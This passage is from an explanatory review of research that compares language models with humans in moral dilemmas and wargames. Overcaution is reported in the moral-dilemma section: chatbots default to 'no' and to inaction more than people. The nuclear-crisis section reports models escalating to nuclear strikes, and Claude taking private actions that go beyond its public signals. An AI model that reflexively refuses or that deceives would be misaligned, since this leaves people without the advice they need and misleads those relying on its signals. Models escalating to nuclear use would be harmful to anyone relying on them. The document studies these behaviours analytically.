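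There is less evidence about choices that depend on other people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) surveys 15 comparisons of people and models in strategic settings. One, a market experiment by del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), found that models' behaviour varied less than people's. That matters for anyone simulating a market with models, because prices depend on how much traders disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 result on opinion surveys, in which models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant view.

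### Moral dilemmas and the habit of saying no

The best-known study of moral decisions suggests that preference training can introduce tendencies people don't have, as well as exaggerate what most people think. An analyst might correct for exaggeration alone. The study, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), compared 285 Americans with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, which all date from 2023 or 2024. The first experiment used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good.

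People often judge harm caused by action more harshly than harm that follows from inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. The models showed this bias more strongly and usually recommended inaction in the moral dilemmas. They were also more altruistic than people in the other problems, but only when altruism didn't require action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant taking action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

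Later experiments put the same question to people and language models in opposite forms, such as whether to leave a meeting to help a flatmate or to stay in it. A consistent adviser who says yes to one should say no to the other. According to 404 Media, in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers shifted by 4.6 percentage points with the wording, while the models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points towards "no". A commander who asked such a model "Should we withdraw?" and then "Should we stay?" might be told "no" both times.

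*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a final experiment that looked for the cause of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, while the pretrained version and Centaur, a version trained on the results of psychology experiments, showed neither. This is good evidence that chatbot training introduced or strengthened the biases in this family of models, though it doesn't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training.

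The formula for preference training offers a partial explanation. If people lean slightly towards inaction and a small $\beta$ exaggerates slight preferences, we would expect the model to have a strong omission bias. This exaggeration cannot explain the preference for "no", because people hardly have that preference. Raters may like answers that sound cautious, since they are judging advice and won't face the consequences of the decision.

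*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives pretraining a larger role. It tested the two stages separately for cognitive biases in general, and concluded that the biases originate in pretraining and that fine-tuning then modifies them. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examined the human tendency to call a harmful side effect intentional but a helpful one accidental. Llama, Mistral and Gemma models reproduced this bias, particularly after fine-tuning. Later training can therefore make a model more like people in one respect and less like them in another, so a general claim that it "removes" or "adds" human bias is hard to support.

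### When the common answer is the better one

An unfaithful copy of human judgement may still give better advice. The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each person is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

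$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

When $p$ is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101. When $p$ is below one half, the probability falls towards 0. If each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

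Sampling from a language model at a low temperature has much the same effect as taking a majority vote. Temperature, usually written $\tau$, is a setting developers use to control how varied a model's output is. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.1, a model that had learned a 60/40 split would give the more common answer 98% of the time. Preference training with a $\beta$ of 0.1 from an equal start involves the same arithmetic. At a temperature near zero, the model always gives the most common answer.

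In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to show that favouring the answer most people prefer can make a model better than the people it copies. They trained small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or telling them which moves were good. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a level of about 1500, well above the players they had learned from.

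At a temperature of 1 the models had no such advantage, and Zhang and colleagues prove why. A perfect imitator plays each move as often as the players do, blunders included, so its average result is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the best player's. Lowering the temperature removes the blunders that only a few players would make. In games by the model trained on the weakest players, this raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions. The model also chose the best move 30% of the time instead of 23%.

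The third model did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the stronger players' moves and suspect that this is the reason. They think a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They also say their result is about removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Models trained on checkable results now find such solutions in mathematics, but they don't do so by majority voting.

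Moral and military advice often lacks the clear standard of quality that chess has. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that human biases and rules of thumb often serve people well, and that developers should judge each one by how well it works in practice. On that view, developers need to check the results before calling a model's departure from human judgement an improvement or a fault.

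### When the common answer is worse

The jury theorem depends heavily on independent errors. Suppose that in one crisis out of five, every adviser relies on the same false intelligence report. Each adviser is right 20% of the time in those crises and 70% of the time in the others, which is 60% overall, as before. But the majority of 101 advisers is now right only about 80% of the time, and adding more advisers barely helps, because nearly every majority is wrong when the report is false. A model that has learned to give the most common answer would be wrong just as consistently in the same crises.

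Consulting several models may not solve this. *The One-Word Census* suggests that models from different companies converge on the same answers. If they do, agreement among five models is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts. Simulating a team with one model may not supply the missing disagreement either. In the carrier game, the models' simulated discussions contained very little disagreement.

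In some strategic situations, the most common answer is a mistake because it is predictable. Suppose a patrol ship can watch either the northern or the southern strait, and a smuggler chooses which one to use. If the patrol picks each strait half the time at random, it catches the smuggler half the time whatever the smuggler does. If the smuggler picks the same way, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing alone. If human commanders watch the north 60% of the time, a smuggler who notices will go south and get caught 40% of the time. A model that exaggerates their habit and picks north 98% of the time would catch that smuggler only 2% of the time, even though its usual recommendation is the one most commanders prefer.

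Crises raise a different problem, because a single adviser may see what the others miss. According to an officer aboard a Soviet submarine during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and Vasily Arkhipov helped to calm him, though historians dispute the details. George Ball's case is better documented. In July 1965 Ball, the American under secretary of state, argued almost alone among President Johnson's senior advisers that the United States could not win in Vietnam and should cut its losses. Johnson sent more troops, but American forces left in 1973 and South Vietnam fell two years later.

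Such stories are a biased sample, since few people remember the dissenters who were wrong. They don't show that a minority is usually right, and a model that gave minority advice at random would be a poor adviser. But a dissenter gives a commander a reason to reconsider. If nine advisers in ten preferred one course to another, and a model started out equally likely to recommend either, preference training with a $\beta$ of 0.1 would leave it recommending the less popular course in about one answer in 3.5 billion.

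The commander would also lose a sign of how close the question was. A commander can infer that a case is doubtful if the staff splits 60 to 40, and that it probably isn't if they split 99 to 1. After the same training, a model asked 100 times would give the majority's answer about 98 times in the first case and 100 in the second.

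## Do models choose as people choose in the same wargame?

The carrier game is still the closest published comparison between language models and national security experts facing the same decisions. Its models, from 2023 and 2024, matched the experts on 9 to 16 of the 21 possible actions. No later study seems to have run a matched game with both experts and the leading models of 2026. Newer comparisons use students or survey respondents, or have experts judge a model's play without playing the same role themselves.

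### The carrier game in 2024

The experts played deputy cabinet officials. In the first round they recommended rules of engagement, including whether a new AI-enabled defence system could choose targets or open fire by itself. Some teams read that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time, and others read 95–99%. The crew's training also varied between teams. In the second round, every team learned that a destroyer using the system had fired on militia vessels and caused heavy Chinese casualties. Some teams then read that China was asserting control over the seas and airspace around Taiwan, and others that it was calling for calm.

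Lamparth and colleagues gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each game, one model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team, about 1,050 words a round, and then stated the team's choices. The real teams averaged between four and five people. Each model played 80 games, with ten simulated teams in each of eight versions of the scenario. The number of experts is given as 107 in the October 2024 conference version of the study and 214 in the later version.

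For 16 of the 21 actions, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 chose the action and how often the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first round, all three models told the ships to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often let the AI system pick targets, provided a person decided whether to fire. In the second round, all three differed from the experts in favouring more defence production at home. Their other differences from the experts varied. GPT-3.5 tended to call up the civilian reserve, GPT-4 to gather intelligence at home, and GPT-4o to launch clandestine operations.

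The choice of model could matter a great deal. GPT-3.5 recommended firing on nearby Chinese vessels in about 23 more games per 100 than GPT-4 or GPT-4o. An analyst who used only one of these models would not have seen the difference.

The models were more like the experts in how they reacted to changes in the scenario. China's posture affected the choices of the experts and all three models, while the weapon's accuracy had no detectable effect on any of them. Only GPT-3.5 reacted to the crew's training.

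### What counts as a match

Failing to find a difference is not the same as finding that two rates are equal. Take an action that half the teams choose. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, a simple comparison of proportions counts a gap as significant only if it exceeds about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{48}+\frac{0.5\times0.5}{80}}\approx 0.18$$

or 18 percentage points. If experts really chose the action 50% of the time and a model 65%, this comparison would miss the difference about six times in ten. So some of GPT-3.5's 16 matches may be real differences that the study was too small to detect.

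The evidence for the differences is stronger. If a model behaved exactly like the experts, we would expect about one of the 21 comparisons to be significant by chance, but GPT-4 differed significantly from the experts in 11 and GPT-4o in 12.

The evidence that experts ignored the weapon's accuracy is even weaker. Splitting the 48 teams in half raises the smallest significant gap to about 28 percentage points, so accuracy could have changed quite a few teams' choices without producing a significant result. A model that also shows no effect therefore matches a result that might change with more players.

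Comparing actions one at a time also ignores which actions are chosen together. Suppose half the expert teams choose both diplomacy and sanctions, and the other half choose neither. A model that picks only diplomacy in half its games and only sanctions in the rest would match both frequencies, yet never produce a plan that any expert team chose. Lamparth and colleagues compared whole sets of choices by projecting them onto a two-dimensional plot, and the models' sets overlapped considerably with the experts'. Their baseline was random choice, which a player who has read the briefing should easily beat.

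### Were the models more aggressive than the experts?

In the carrier study, the models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though some also made more use of the AI weapon for targeting. On the study's overall score for aggressiveness, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 started below the experts and moved up towards their level as they wrote longer discussions. Only GPT-4o tended to go past that level. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) omits much of this when it summarises the study as finding models "significantly more aggressive than human participants".

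The models did respond to China's posture, although Payne also describes them as unable to reflect variation in the opponent. The description of the players on their own team made no detectable difference.

The score is coarse. Of the 14 entries on the second round's list, 12 count as aggressive, including deterrence, defence and gathering foreign intelligence. Only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. A team that gathers intelligence to avoid a misunderstanding therefore gets the same mark as one that launches a cyberattack. In the first round, even leaving both targeting and firing to a human counts as aggressive. Lamparth and colleagues call the classification subjective and use it only to compare players with each other, which is reasonable.

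The study used the same labels to test whether teams behaved consistently from one round to the next. The table shows how likely a team was to act aggressively in round two, given what it did in round one.

| Players | Actions matching the experts | After an aggressive action | After a de-escalatory action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 94% | 65% | 29 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% | 13 points |
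| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% | 14 points |

A cautious start made later aggression less likely for experts and models alike, and GPT-4 came closest to the experts' pattern. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most individual actions but was furthest from this pattern, so which model is "most human" depends on the measure. The experts' 65% has a 95% interval from 50% to 78%, and all the percentages are high partly because so few of the possible responses are labelled non-aggressive.

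### Orders and discussion

The researchers also tested the models without the president's three priorities in their briefing. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 recommended firing on Chinese vessels in 17 more games per 100 and letting the system fire automatically in 14 more. GPT-4 ordered ships to hold fire unless fired upon in 24 fewer games per 100, and made them wait for the president's approval in 24 fewer. GPT-4o changed only how often it ordered ships to hold fire unless fired upon, by 10 games per 100. In the second round, the priorities had no significant effect on any model.

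A human adviser might have made the same shift as GPT-3.5. One of the president's priorities was to avoid an escalating crisis, but the lives of American service members came first, and an adviser might conclude that crews need more freedom to shoot. Every expert team received the priorities, so nobody knows how the experts would have played without them. The experiment shows that the models were sensitive to their orders and interpreted them in different ways, but it can't show that people would have reacted differently.

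Longer discussions also led the models to choose more actions in total, which took them further from the experts, even as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closer on aggressiveness. The researchers chose the 1,050-word length after seeing these results, which is a sensible way to set up a simulation but means that they tuned the final comparison using the experts' answers. A planner simulating a new crisis would have no expert results to check against and would have to guess how long the imaginary advisers should talk.

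### Teams that agree too easily

In the simulated discussions, each official spoke almost exactly once, stated a preference and usually agreed with the previous speaker. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players should disagree more did not change it. But the quality of the discussion improved from GPT-3.5 to the later models, and the researchers expected further improvement.

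One model wrote all the parts in those games, which may have reduced disagreement, but simulated groups also agreed more often than human groups when each participant was played separately. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, simulated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each artificial participant started from the answer that one real participant had given before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement. The simulated groups did so 85% of the time with a DeepSeek model in its ordinary chat mode and 96% of the time in its reasoning mode.

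In chat mode, much of the agreement seems to have come from seeing what others wrote, while in reasoning mode most copies of the model arrived at the same answer on their own. When Shao hid the other participants' messages, full agreement fell from 87% of groups to 31% in chat mode, but only from 100% to 91% in reasoning mode. However, after Shao replaced the puzzle's familiar letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74% of all reasoning-mode groups agreed on a wrong answer.

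A logic puzzle is an imperfect stand-in for a crisis because it has a correct solution. Results for foreign-policy decisions are more mixed. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recreated experiments in which people had made such decisions alone, in groups of equals, or in groups with a leader who had the final say. The experiments included 771 human groups. GPT-4o played each participant separately, using a profile based on a real respondent's survey answers.

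In groups with a leader, the simulated advisers disagreed slightly more than people did when choosing between a certain and a risky response to an epidemic. The average variance in their final answers was 0.178, against 0.142 for people, on a scale from zero to one. The simulated advisers disagreed less than half as much as people about whether a military incident had been deliberate, and less than a third as much about a proposal credited to different authors. These figures cover only groups in which every simulated member gave a usable final answer, about half of those eligible.

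The transcripts suggest that the simulated advisers disagreed in the epidemic task, and held their positions, because their profiles described some as cautious and others as comfortable with risk. In the military incident, they focused on the words "without further information" in the question and agreed to wait for better intelligence, even when the incident had killed people. Human participants took the deaths as a sign of hostile intent.

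The overall effects were more similar. In five of six group comparisons, changing the scenario moved the human and simulated groups in the same direction, and in four the effect was also statistically significant in both groups or in neither. This may be enough for Zhu and colleagues' purpose, choosing which experiments to run on people. But GPT-4o was more than two years old by then, and the human participants were survey respondents rather than officials.

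### Persona prompts

Wargame designers want models that can play particular characters, such as a cautious admiral or a hawkish minister. The usual method is a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person. This failed in the carrier game, where Lamparth and colleagues described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, then every player as an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the actions of any model in either round.

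The lack of a difference between players described as pacifists and players described as sociopaths is informative. With 80 games for each description, a simple comparison would detect a gap of 25 percentage points about nine times in ten, and real pacifists and sociopaths would very likely differ by at least that much on whether to open fire. The study also found no effect from varying the players' age, gender and profession, but that result is less informative because those effects might be small among people too.

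The same weakness appears in other games, with some hints about its cause. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, used a game of world conquest similar to Risk. Before play began, a language model set numerical priorities for the player, such as how readily to attack a stronger army. Giving the model a persona barely changed these priorities. Personas had clearer effects when the model answered a personality questionnaire in character and a fixed formula then turned its answers into priorities. With this method, personas described as strategic thinkers also won more.

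Instructions about style can backfire. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested models on the board game Ludo, in positions where a player could either capture an opponent's piece or move to safety. Telling Anthropic's Haiku model to play safely raised its capture rate from 66% to 88%. A "greedy" persona was the most effective, probably because it gave the model the concrete goal of advancing pieces towards home.

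A game's story may affect a model's behaviour more than the persona the model is given. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) compared three text games with the same rules and actions but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a murder. Across 1,890 sessions, the story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the persona. The persona effects that persisted across stories came from words that named actions. Removing those words from one persona cut its consistency across stories by 95%.

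This suggests writing that an admiral asks for a second source before authorising fire, rather than that the admiral is cautious. But the designer has then supplied the judgement the model was meant to provide. Seeing where that rule leads over several rounds may still be useful, but the result depends on the designer having understood the admiral correctly.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers, in a crisis over a drilling platform off Svalbard. The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia recognised its mixture of legal claims, deniable operations and economic pressure as Russian, but found its play too measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat, and it lacked the volatility and personal risk-taking they associate with the Kremlin.

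Wolfe attributes this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and assigned weights to Russian institutions but did not describe Vladimir Putin's attitude to risk. Wolfe proposes adding a profile of the leader's triggers and tolerance for danger. This would probably make the play more convincing to the specialists, since their own view of Putin would presumably shape the profile, but it would not show that the model predicts Russia better. No human team played Russia in the same game, so the exercise measured how plausible the moves looked, which is close to the least demanding standard of fidelity.

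Even a profile that works on average may produce effects that people don't show. In the epidemic task, the survey profiles brought the spread of GPT-4o's answers much closer to that of people. Zhu and colleagues then checked whether the same personal traits made people and models more sensitive to changes in a scenario. In 108 comparisons, people showed 6 significant effects and the model showed 11, with no overlap. Chance would produce about 6 in 108 tests, so there may have been few real effects for the model to reproduce. But an analyst might still have mistaken the model's 11 effects for facts about people.

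### Six newer models and groups of students

Models from early 2026 have been compared with people in some richer games, though not with experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of these models with groups of graduate students in the United States. The students had played through crises in the Middle East, the Arctic and around Taiwan, and a wildfire in the United States. Each group represented a government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political option per round, each from a menu of three to six. The table shows how often each model picked the same option as the students.

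| Model | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Choosing at random from three to six options would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time. The better scores in round one are clearly above that range, but none of the scores in round two are. Exact agreement is a strict measure, because similar choices count as mismatches. Playing the United States in the Taiwan crisis, the students imposed sanctions on Chinese Communist Party members, sent ships through the strait and proposed a summit. Gemini cut semiconductor exports to China by 10%, also sent ships through the strait and arranged a phone call. These policies are similar, but only one of the three counts as a match.

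Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people diverge as a crisis becomes more complicated, but the study's design allows a simpler explanation. The students heard and discussed the results of round one before they chose again. The prompt asked the models for both rounds at once, for every government in the crisis, so they had to make their second set of choices without knowing how the other players had acted. Students in that position might also have chosen differently.

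The mix of scenarios also changed, because the wildfire exercise, which had the highest agreement, lasted only one round and so raised only the first-round scores. The samples were small too, with 63 choices in the first round and 45 in the second. If we treat the choices as independent, the drop is larger than chance would easily produce for Gemini, Claude and Mistral, but not for the other three models.

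A more basic problem is that each decision has only one human answer. If many student groups had faced the same choice and split 60/30/10, two groups picked at random would agree only $0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=46\%$ of the time. A model that reproduced the split perfectly would also score 46%. One that always gave the most common answer would score 60% and look more human, even though its answers never varied. Without a second group of students for each decision, we can't tell whether Gemini's 54% is poor or about as good as anyone could do.

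Instructors had rated the severity of every option from low to extreme, and the ratings of the chosen options rose in round two for the students and for all six models. Solopova and colleagues call this escalation, which normally means a move that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict. But the scale seems to measure how large a step is, whether it is a threat or a concession. For the United States in the Taiwan game, the most "severe" diplomatic option was to lift all trade restrictions on Chinese goods. The models also chose their moves for both rounds together, so their larger second steps can't have been a reaction to anything another player did.

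The models justified their choices in similar ways. Between 34% and 38% of their main arguments concerned strategic stability and avoiding escalation, and 17% to 21% were economic. GPT-4o labelled the arguments, and human reviewers checked a subset. The largest category covers deterrence as well as restraint, so arguments for sending warships and for withdrawing them could both fall into it. The study reports no comparable analysis of the students' reasons, so it doesn't show whether students would have argued differently.

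### What human players can stand for

The difference between students and officials may matter less than it seems for some purposes. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Joshua Kertzer of 162 paired experiments on elites and members of the public. In over 98% of cases, a change in the scenario shifted both groups' responses in the same direction, and in almost 90% the size of the effect did not differ. The exceptions include nuclear issues, where other studies have found fairly large gaps.

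Those experiments measured how people respond when something in the scenario changes. They don't show that students and officials choose the same options equally often to begin with. An analyst might therefore trust students to show whether a more hostile China makes people readier to fire, but should be more careful about using them to estimate how many officials would fire. The student simulations compared how often options were chosen, and they also lacked the professional habits of experienced players.

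Expert players also have limits as a benchmark. The participants in the carrier game had security backgrounds, but they were pretending to be deputy cabinet officials, and no lives depended on their choices. Even if a model matched those choices perfectly, that would not show how closely it matched officials in a real crisis, and adding more expert teams would not show this either.

League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, add in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games push human players towards action more than real life does. Players who have given up a day to manage a crisis may not want to spend it waiting. Their backgrounds and state of mind that day also affect the result in ways that no designer can fully control. League and Dawson argue that we should hold AI players to the standard of flawed human play rather than perfection.

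Running a game with many different human teams averages out some of their quirks, but running it a thousand times with one model repeats whatever bias that model has. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. The 80 games that each model played in the carrier study gave a fairly precise picture of that model, but they could not replace games played by 80 teams of different people.

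Models' choices can also be compared with decisions in real crises, where people were not role-playing and faced real consequences. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' moves in a simulated dispute over Greenland with records of how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. But a model may have read about how those disputes ended. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. An analyst can change the facts of a past crisis until memory no longer helps the model, but then there is no record of what real leaders would have done.

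## Why do models escalate in simulated nuclear crises?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but language models playing governments in simulated crises have used them many times. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), put eight copies of one model in charge of eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The study ran five models ten times from each of three starting situations. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat launched nuclear attacks from all three starting situations, though these made up at most about one action in 500. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. All the models built up their armed forces, even when no country had attacked another.

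*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) also found that violence grew over time in 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. On the study's scale, the models' tolerance of civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Real wars often get bloodier as they go on, so this increase doesn't show that models escalate more than people.

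The most comprehensive study of newer models is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, from February 2026. Unlike the carrier study, it had no human control group, so it can't show whether people would have escalated less in the same games.

### Payne's tournament

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The two sides were fictional superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had the larger army. In the seven scenarios, they competed over things such as the loyalty of allies or a deposit of rare minerals.

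On each turn, a model first wrote a reflection on the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own abilities, then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action that could differ from the signal. Both sides moved simultaneously. Claude exploited the gap between signal and action most effectively. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but in the range that included nuclear threats and limited nuclear use, its actions went further than its signals 70% of the time.

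The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Another 11 covered diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, and the top ten were nuclear. The table shows how far up the ladder the games went.

| | Nuclear signalling or higher | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
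|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which at least one side went this far | 100% | 95% | 76% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first row counts games, and the others count each model's 14 appearances, including both sides of its game against itself. The rates for games are higher because a game counts if either side crosses the threshold. For example, about 76% of games included a strategic nuclear threat, but the average model made one in 43% of its appearances.

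The 95% figure for tactical nuclear use may be somewhat higher than the rate of actual use, because it counts every move at or above that rung. Two of the higher rungs are threats against cities rather than attacks. Claude described one of these threats as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne reports three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions. The most conciliatory action any of them took was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, and less often after moves at or above the tactical threshold.

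GPT-5.2 escalated more often in games with a deadline. In the nine games without one, it mostly held back, crossing the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances and losing all four of its matches against other models. Payne's (2026) description of the models for a general audience in *Shall we play a game?*, "When losing, they escalated or died trying", doesn't fit GPT-5.2 in those games. In the 12 games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold in all eight of its appearances and won six. In one race for mineral rights, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

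The deadline may not have caused all of this change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories and often higher stakes, as Payne acknowledges. Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of a first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. That would suggest that the deadline itself mattered, but Payne's list of scenarios for the nine open-ended games doesn't include this one.

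Random accidents made some outcomes look more deliberate than they were. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that the program would move the action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. Only the side that had the accident was told about it. At a 10% risk, a side that makes 20 such moves has an 88% chance of at least one accident, so it's unsurprising that 86% of games had one.

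Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars were accidents. In one game it had chosen to issue a final warning, and in the other to launch several tactical strikes. Gemini made the tournament's only deliberate choice of all-out nuclear war. An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike, so some tactical strikes may have been unintended too. Opponents responded to accidental moves as if they were deliberate.

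### A written record full of threats

Panda and Reddie attribute the escalation to the text that models learn from. The classic works of nuclear strategy, by writers such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, concentrate on threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer authors have worked out how to end a nuclear war after a limited strike, or how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is worse. Governments add to this imbalance by publicly overstating their willingness to carry out threats, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them. Officials who question those threats usually do so in private, and those discussions are not in the training data.

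Rivera and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation in 2024, and one of their results fits it. GPT-4-Base, which had only been pretrained, chose nuclear attacks for about 7% of its actions, while GPT-4, which had further training, chose none. A base model is the closest we can get to a model shaped only by the written record. But GPT-4-Base also followed instructions poorly, and the researchers gave it a shorter prompt that left out the history of past actions. It justified one nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it", which sounds more like casual online writing than deterrence theory.

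Developers train language models on broadly similar text, so that text doesn't easily explain why the models played the same scenario very differently. In the test of alliance loyalty, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and lasted 16 turns. GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

The training text explanation also doesn't account for why GPT-5.2's behaviour changed so much from one scenario to another. A briefing about an imminent attack may lead a model to draw on the most warlike part of its training text, but in that case the briefing matters as much as the text.

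### Training that discourages escalation

Payne's own hypothesis about preference training mainly explains restraint. Raters reward answers that seem harmless, so a model may learn to avoid escalating even in a game that rewards escalation. Payne argues that this gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation but not an absolute prohibition. A deadline could lead the model to escalate, but it still showed some restraint. It described its tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and never chose the top rung of the escalation ladder.

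Panda and Reddie describe this as a hypothesis about training that makes models "escalation-happy", which is nearly the reverse of what Payne proposes.

The hypothesis fits the difference between GPT-4 and its base version. It also fits the preference for inaction that Cheung, Maier and Lieder found when they gave chatbots moral dilemmas, because letting a border slowly move is a form of inaction, unlike mobilising an army.

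The behaviour of the other two models is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that preference training caused GPT-5.2's restraint. Anthropic and Google also use human preferences in training, yet Claude crossed the tactical threshold in 86% of its appearances and Gemini in 79%. For the hypothesis to hold, the companies' methods must differ in some way that matters, and outsiders don't have the details to check. Payne accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove the hypothesis.

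### What the game rewards

The rules of the tournament offer a simpler explanation for some of the escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two. If we ignore some special rules for nuclear moves, and write $a$ and $b$ for the values of the two sides' rungs, the first side's gain is

$$\Delta T = k(a-b),\qquad k>0$$

A higher $a$ brings more territory whatever the opponent does, so conceding always brings less than holding still, and holding still brings less than attacking. A side won outright once its advantage reached five points, and if time ran out, the side with more territory won. The models didn't receive the numerical values of the rungs, but they received both sides' actions and the results after every turn, so they could learn that escalation gained territory.

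Real crises usually have outcomes that both sides prefer to war, but in this game one side's gain was always the other's loss, and neither could win by reaching a settlement. Two sides exchanging tactical nuclear strikes would each lose about 23% of their conventional forces per turn, but deaths didn't affect the result. On the last turn before a deadline, the opponent had no chance to retaliate. GPT-5.2's late nuclear strikes made sense within the game because nothing that would happen afterwards counted.

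The briefings also encouraged escalation. All seven scenarios warned of the consequences of losing, backing down or failing to act. The first-strike scenario told each side that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In this scenario, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war on turn four. Claude received the same briefing but pointed out that the intelligence had significant gaps. It opened by returning its forces to their starting positions and eventually won.

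The briefings may also have shaped what looked like the models' personalities. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because its responses often described its unpredictability as a strategy. But the profile of one of the two leaders already called him unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and Gemini's explanations quoted from that profile. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style. The profiles therefore probably don't explain all the differences between the models, though they could still have exaggerated them.

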